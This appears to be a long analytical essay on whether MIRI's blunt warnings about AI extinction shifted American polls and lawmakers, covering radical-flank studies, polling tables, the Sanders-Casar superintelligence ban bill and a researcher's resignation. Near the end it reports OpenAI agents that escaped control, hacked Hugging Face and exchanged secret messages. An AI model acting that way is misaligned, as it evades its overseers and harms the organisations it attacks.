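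The six policies did not include a halt. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, and this led most of them to favor a binding international agreement, which is closer to MIRI's treaty. The same worry seems to have led Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance to oppose regulation altogether.

### What an extreme group does for its moderate neighbors

Blunt warnings might help moderates even if they convince few people of MIRI's own view. Social scientists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing the "radical flank effect". It is positive if the moderates look sensible by comparison, and negative if the public lumps everyone together and dismisses the whole movement. Some of Scott Alexander's readers, who were put off by MIRI and took AI risk seriously only later, might be an example of the negative effect.

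*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group and then about a moderate group, which was the same for everyone. The researchers separately varied whether the first group used peaceful or radical tactics and whether its agenda was radical.

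In the first experiment, on animal rights, activists with radical tactics blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, while a group with a radical agenda wanted to end all human use of animals for food. In the second, on climate change, the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at cars. The radical agenda was to stop using fossil fuels within a year, and the milder one was to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years.

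In both experiments, people who had read about radical tactics were slightly more supportive of the moderate group than people who hadn't, by about 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who had read about them would be more supportive than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time. The radical agenda had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

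MIRI's agenda is extremely radical, but its tactics are conventional: books, talks and draft treaties. On this evidence, its demands probably do little to make moderate groups more popular or a safety-testing bill look modest, though there is no sign that they hurt those groups. They are more likely to reduce support for MIRI itself. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda reduced average support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics reduced it less, from 3.94 to 2.99.

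The comparison with MIRI is loose, though. Giving up meat, or gasoline within a year, would disrupt most people's daily lives, whereas MIRI would let people keep the AI tools they already have. People also have long-held opinions about animal rights and climate change, but superintelligence is new to most of them.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with less consistent results. In the first, with 485 people in Britain, about a dispute over university catering, the presence of a violent group increased support for the peaceful one. In the second, with 455 people in the United States, about a campaign against fracking, the main effect was that the violent group lost support when people could compare it with a peaceful one. The paper also reviews research on real protests, where the findings are just as mixed. One study found that a green party won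 fewer votes near the sites of environmental sabotage, while another predicted that conservatives would be more supportive of Black Lives Matter's main policy goals if some nearby protests were violent and others peaceful.

In both of Simpson and colleagues' experiments, "radical" meant violent. The closest matches in the AI movement are the firebomber and the Stop AI co-founder accused of making threats, not MIRI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the threats, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Simpson and colleagues suspect that a moderate group gains more when it distances itself from radicals in this way.

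The researchers also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. Sriram Krishnan invited that connection when he called the firebombing the logical outcome of the book's title. The design of their experiment probably also favored a positive result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could hardly miss the contrast. Someone who half remembers a news story about AI activists may not know which group it concerned.

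### What Americans tell pollsters

Much of the public was worried before MIRI's campaign had properly started. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters on the one-sentence statement that AI scientists and executives had signed two months earlier. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify how likely extinction is or what anyone would have to give up.

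Three years later, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is slightly higher than the 2023 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because voters in 2023 were asked to judge a statement about priorities, not to describe their own concern.

Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to change. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who are more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports answers about extinction itself by ideology.

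Two other poll series concern AI's effects in general. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported an earlier Quinnipiac poll on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported a similar question from a Bentley University and Gallup survey.

| Answer | Source | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
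| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 52% (2023) | 52% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Bloomberg | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| AI does more harm than good | Semafor | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% |

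Gallup (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes toward AI before the latest decline, and MIRI was already warning the public during those years. Whatever caused the recent change, concern about extinction grew among liberals and stayed nearly the same among conservatives.

The gap matters to MIRI, which had tried to reach both sides, for example by sending Soares on Steve Bannon's podcast. It also appears in answers to broader questions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

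Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, commenting on the Quinnipiac University Poll. Moderates might like this result because it suggests that a speaker who starts with misuse has a larger audience. Soares accuses timid advocates of talking about misuse to avoid talking about extinction. Most of that larger audience, however, would apparently listen to a warning about survival as well.

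### Slowing down, stopping and caring enough to vote

People can worry about extinction without supporting a halt. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some people may think stopping means giving up the AI they already use, which MIRI doesn't ask for. A question about stopping only superintelligence could get a different answer.

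Milder measures are very popular. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. These answers are at least as consistent with support for a bill like SB 1047 as with support for MIRI's position.

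Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely consider it a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

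About 25 of every 27 voters who expected extinction cared more about at least two other issues. The rest, who also gave AI a high priority, made up 2% of the electorate. They were only about a third of the 6% who named AI as a priority, so most of the voters who cared a great deal about AI had some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Duleba's idea that people who believe AI will kill them and their children will refuse to compromise. Some respondents may have called extinction likely without much thought, or imagined it centuries away. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do. Soares could reply that almost nobody has yet explained the danger to them as though it were real and urgent. The survey also took place before the Hugging Face attack, which strongly affected the August focus groups.

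Trippenbach and colleagues think the main obstacle is that the public gives AI low priority. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They argue that when the public cares little about an issue, politicians mostly listen to powerful interests, which here include the technology lobby. By that reasoning, MIRI would gain more by persuading a few million already worried voters to put AI first than by raising the 73% to 80%.

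## Whether lawmakers moved, and whether MIRI moved them

In the essay on courage that MIRI published, Soares said that in June 2025 some members of Congress were praising his and Yudkowsky's book in private, but that none would endorse it publicly. He thought there was a real chance that politicians would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of that year.

On 12 August 2026 the news site Salon published an article titled *Bernie Sanders' AI warnings are being ignored in the Senate*. Within seven weeks, Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and briefed fellow senators in private, and a Democratic congressman had announced a second bill, citing a "civilizational extinction risk".

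### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote the bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Associated Press, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, “slow it down”’*, 2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to show the department their plans before developing such a system and get its approval before releasing one (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

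People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

This is much closer to MIRI's program than SB 1047 or the state laws are, because it would stop companies from building superintelligence instead of making them report on their precautions. In one respect it goes further than MIRI, which wants people to build superintelligence eventually. But MIRI would limit the number of chips anyone may use, since it doubts that people can recognize a dangerous system in time, while Sanders and Casar mostly define what they forbid by what a system can do. They would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which MIRI would consider far too late.

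Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". When MIRI sought endorsements for the book in 2025, most people who worked in AI declined to comment. A few now say much the same thing as MIRI under their own names, in support of a law that would constrain their employers.

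The Alliance for Secure AI, a more moderate group, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting the subject but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". The experiments on radical flanks suggest that moderates may gain from distancing themselves in this way, though the radicals in those experiments used violence.

The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sanders is still pressing for it. According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, 2026), he repeated his demands for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

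### Would it outlaw the AI people already use?

The bill also prohibits systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Del Schlangen objected in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would ban AI that companies already run. The bill prohibits developing, possessing or funding a system that has any one of the listed traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they wrote that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. By their description, leading laboratories already have forbidden systems.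 Schlangen added that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That may well be his intention, but the objection is to the bill's wording. If Schlangen is right, the bill is stricter than MIRI's draft agreement, which lets people keep using existing AI. The sponsors could fix this by exempting models released before a certain date, or by requiring companies to remove the forbidden capabilities. Sanders's office already lists the supervised removal of dangerous capabilities among the department's tasks.

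The objection also bears on Buck Shlegeris's argument with Soares over SB 1047. Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would be easier to attack, and Schlangen's article is such an attack. But the weakness Schlangen found comes from a broad definition, not from the sponsors' talk of extinction. A bill could state the danger just as frankly and define its terms more carefully.

### Narrower bills

In November Casar proposed a narrower measure, writing "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. In a podcast interview he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the next Congress and might even win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. That bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so the skinny bill would need its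 own definition.

Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, had already announced a similar measure. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and would add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the ban as a temporary part of a broader package of regulation. Khanna also wanted an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

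These proposals are much smaller than the halt MIRI wants, but Casar and Khanna don't play down the danger. Khanna named extinction and asked for a limited ban. Zvi Mowshowitz recommended roughly this approach to people who want small measures, and Khanna's example suggests that a legislator can combine a blunt warning with a modest request.

In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were drafting a separate, bipartisan AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

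Soares had used Cruz as an example of a politician who didn't understand the danger. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on his podcast how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Cruz was rather dismissive, which some of Soares's friends took as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Cruz was beginning to think about the subject. In September 2026 Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". This fits Soares's reading, although his friends could reply that twenty months of news had changed Cruz's mind.

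### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) described AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills that voters blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These are the nearer concerns that moderates suggest starting with.

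*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) found little sign that AI swayed votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favoring safety rules did well, and strong legislation became much more likely.

Any such law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. At the United Nations in September, Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He has since accepted some voluntary measures. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). But MIRI's treaty needs Trump's agreement more than anyone else's, and he still describes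 AI as a race.

### Company leaders and a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By September Amodei, Altman and Musk all disagreed with Trump over government oversight. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act.

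Amodei went furthest in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The table compares his delay with the other proposals.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long |
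|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Frontier AI development worldwide | Until people know how to build superintelligence safely |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Permanently |
| The same act | Advanced AI development in the United States | Until a new department has written safety rules |
| Khanna's act | Self-improving AI | Until federal safeguards exist |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Self-improving AI | Until people have better control of the situation |
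| Amodei's delay | Anthropic's training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Casar criticized relying on voluntary restraint, saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

But earlier voluntary promises were useful to him. When he and Sanders announced their bill, they quoted promises by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if a system became too dangerous, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. They presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. Leahy and Alfour had attacked people who promoted policies of this kind while privately wanting a stop. Three years later, two legislators used those policies to argue for a stop, which is roughly how moderates expect small steps to work.

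### MIRI's contacts with lawmakers

MIRI had access to politicians. Malo Bourgon attended the Senate majority leader's forum in 2023, and Soares has been meeting congressional staff since that summer. Soares wrote that his private meetings with elected officials in Washington were going so well that he told Yudkowsky the time was ripe, which is partly why they wrote the book.

Connecting those meetings to a bill is much harder. Soares didn't name the members of Congress who praised the book in private, so outsiders can't check whether any of them later spoke up. Sanders and Casar explained their reasons at length in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, and mentioned neither MIRI nor the book. Politicians often don't mention the people who influenced them, especially controversial ones, so this omission is only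 weak evidence against MIRI's influence.

Sanders had plenty of other sources. In the summer of 2025, before the book came out, he said he had just talked to a very knowledgeable person who feared that people would lose control of AI. According to *‘Slow this thing down’*, he and Khanna met senior leaders of prominent technology companies in California in February 2026, but declined to say which ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who had criticized Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post. Ladish is part of a wider effort by AI safety advocates to warn the public through influencers and sponsored posts.

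The most visible influence is Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. On a panel that Sanders convened in the spring, Tegmark complained that AI was less regulated than sandwiches, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Announcing the bill in September, Casar said that AI was less regulated than the average food truck. Tegmark also told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that he wants an "FDA for AI". The bill's new department, which would approve advanced systems before their release, looks more like that than like MIRI's limit on chips. Tegmark's institute had also gathered signatures in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. None of this proves that Casar or Sanders got their ideas from him, and Tegmark may have learned some of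 his own from Yudkowsky.

Tegmark also spoke at Sanders's private Senate briefing on 16 September. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), the other speakers named beforehand were Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of the three works for MIRI. Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, which Rob Bensinger had criticized for playing down its fears.

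The day before the briefing, Sanders appeared alongside Steve Bannon at a Washington conference on AI. Bannon had interviewed Soares on his podcast a year earlier, so MIRI had at least reached one of the two. Javaid and Huo (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* that the two men agree AI needs curbs but are far apart on what those should be.

MIRI's best documented link to the events of that month is Jacob Coxon's contact with Soares before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It suggests that MIRI's warnings mattered to at least one insider whose own warning reached Congress. But Congress reacted to Coxon's resignation, which Soares had advised against.

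### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's direct briefings on extinction are the closest test of whether blunt speech works when it comes from someone other than MIRI. In 2026, Alfour counted 112 British lawmakers who had backed ControlAI's campaign.

That is a better result than private praise, because each of those politicians accepted some risk of ridicule. But they are a small minority. The two houses of the British Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, so 112 is at most about 8%. Better evidence about the method would be the share of people ControlAI briefed who went on to sign, and how many of the signers were already worried.

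The campaign may have had some effect beyond the signatures. In the days after Coxon's resignation, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. If ControlAI had briefed both of them, that would support Alfour's view that politicians mainly need somebody to explain the danger, but only weakly, because politicians in the United States who had never met ControlAI were reacting to the same news.

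### The order of events

If the book alone had moved Congress, some of that movement should have come soon after its publication in September 2025. Six months later, on 24 March 2026, Soares was a guest on a podcast episode titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026). Its introduction recalls the open letters and draft bills of a few years before, then says, "And then: we moved on," as people started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. This is one producer's impression, and polls found that the public was as worried as before, but the title suggests that people were talking about AI extinction less than when the book came out.

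| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February and March | Polls find that a majority now opposes data centers |
| 24 March | The podcast asks why people stopped talking about the apocalypse |
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face; 1,100 employees ask for tools to pace AI |
| 12 August | Salon's headline about the Senate ignoring Sanders |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
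| The following week | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 16 September | Sanders's briefing for senators |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |
| 29 September | Reports of Khanna's bill |

Coxon's resignation came after the Sanders bill, so it can't have prompted the bill, but it does seem to have prompted much of what followed. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credited the resignation with drawing wide attention to AI safety. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that growing numbers of lawmakers wanted new rules after warnings from two Anthropic researchers. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency."

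AI misbehavior is the most likely reason for the bill itself. Sanders and Casar cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. They quoted the OpenAI agents' secret messages, including "We should obey collective", and complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Shlegeris's explanation, that AI simply got better, is hard to separate from this one, since weaker agents could not have carried out the attack. It also has some evidence of its own. Casar posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

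Famous scientists gave lawmakers credible people to quote. When Sanders introduced the bill, he said that scientists had been clear about the existential threat. But Hinton had been warning the public since he left Google in May 2023, so his warnings alone can't explain why Congress reacted in the late summer of 2026. The same is true of MIRI's warnings. Either set of warnings could still have been necessary, because a politician who had never heard of the danger might have treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure.

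Anger about jobs and data centers had also been building. Before he tried to ban superintelligence, Sanders joined Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in proposing a moratorium on building AI data centers, to allow time for federal rules (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). In June, also before the attempted ban, he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. These grievances help to explain why confronting AI companies became popular, but they don't explain why anyone would choose to ban superintelligence, since a ban would not lower electricity bills.

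### Why one resignation reached 100 million views

Coxon's message was hardly new, but the post drew far more views than earlier warnings from people inside AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that it had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 and about a million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

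Lichtenberg attributed the difference mostly to timing. When Hinton left Google, data centers were not yet a political issue. By the summer of 2026, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict them. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of that year.

He also suggested a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". The more often people hear a belief repeated, the more plausible it seems, so more of them repeat it, even without new evidence. An early post may start the process just because a website's algorithm happened to promote it.

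A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even among sensible people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each senator privately gets a hint about whether AI is dangerous, and that each hint is right 60% of the time. An alarming hint then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Two senators get alarming hints and speak out. A third, who started with even odds, gets a reassuring one:

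odds of danger = 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.5

The third senator therefore has good reason to join the first two, and so does every later senator, whatever their own hints suggest. A hundred alarmed senators would provide no more evidence than the first two did. If AI were safe, the first two would both be misled 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

Lichtenberg pointed out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also spread silence. If the first two senators say nothing, a third who is privately alarmed may reasonably conclude there is little to worry about. Soares described something like this in 2025, when he hoped the book would get people who kept their fears to themselves to speak up. So the theory doesn't count against MIRI, but it does mean that the size of the reaction is weak evidence about whether Coxon was right, and that small differences in who spoke first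 may have mattered a great deal.

Coxon's post was much blunter than Leike's, though Lichtenberg called Leike's "nearly identical". Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon's post drew about 16 times as many views. Serving colleagues then backed him up, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Bluntness and confirmation from insiders may both have helped, but Coxon also posted two months after the Hugging Face attack, and one comparison can't separate these causes.

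### Whether blunt speakers prepared the ground

Soares told Shlegeris in 2025 that blunt people had been presenting arguments and demonstrations to Congress for years. On this account, the events of 2026 had such a large effect partly because lawmakers already knew how to interpret them.

The content of the Sanders bill gives this some support. A government worried about hacking would normally ask for better security or make companies pay for the damage. Sanders and Casar responded to the attack by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and an effort to extend it worldwide. Somebody had to have spread that idea beforehand, and Yudkowsky had been demanding a worldwide stop since 2023. But Tegmark's institute had also been campaigning, so the credit may belong more to blunt speakers in general than to MIRI.

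The August focus groups point slightly the other way, since the Hugging Face attack alarmed participants who hadn't had years of preparation. But they heard about the attack from a script that connected it to catastrophe, and Soares thinks blunt speakers made that connection for Congress.

Better records could help show whether MIRI influenced lawmakers. If MIRI published the dates of its meetings with congressional offices, with the names removed if necessary, a researcher could check whether offices it had briefed before July 2026 called for a ban sooner than similar offices it hadn't briefed. Drafts of the Sanders bill, and interviews with the staff who wrote it, might show where the ban and the list of precursor traits came from. Outsiders can't easily get the drafts, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. Lobbying disclosures don't help much, since they list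 the chamber a lobbyist contacted but not the member.

ControlAI could run a cleaner test by choosing at random which legislators to brief first, since it can't brief them all at once. It could then count how many in each group speak publicly about extinction before it briefs the second group. Both groups would see the same resignations, hacking incidents and electricity bills in the meantime, so a difference too large to be chance would probably come from the briefings.
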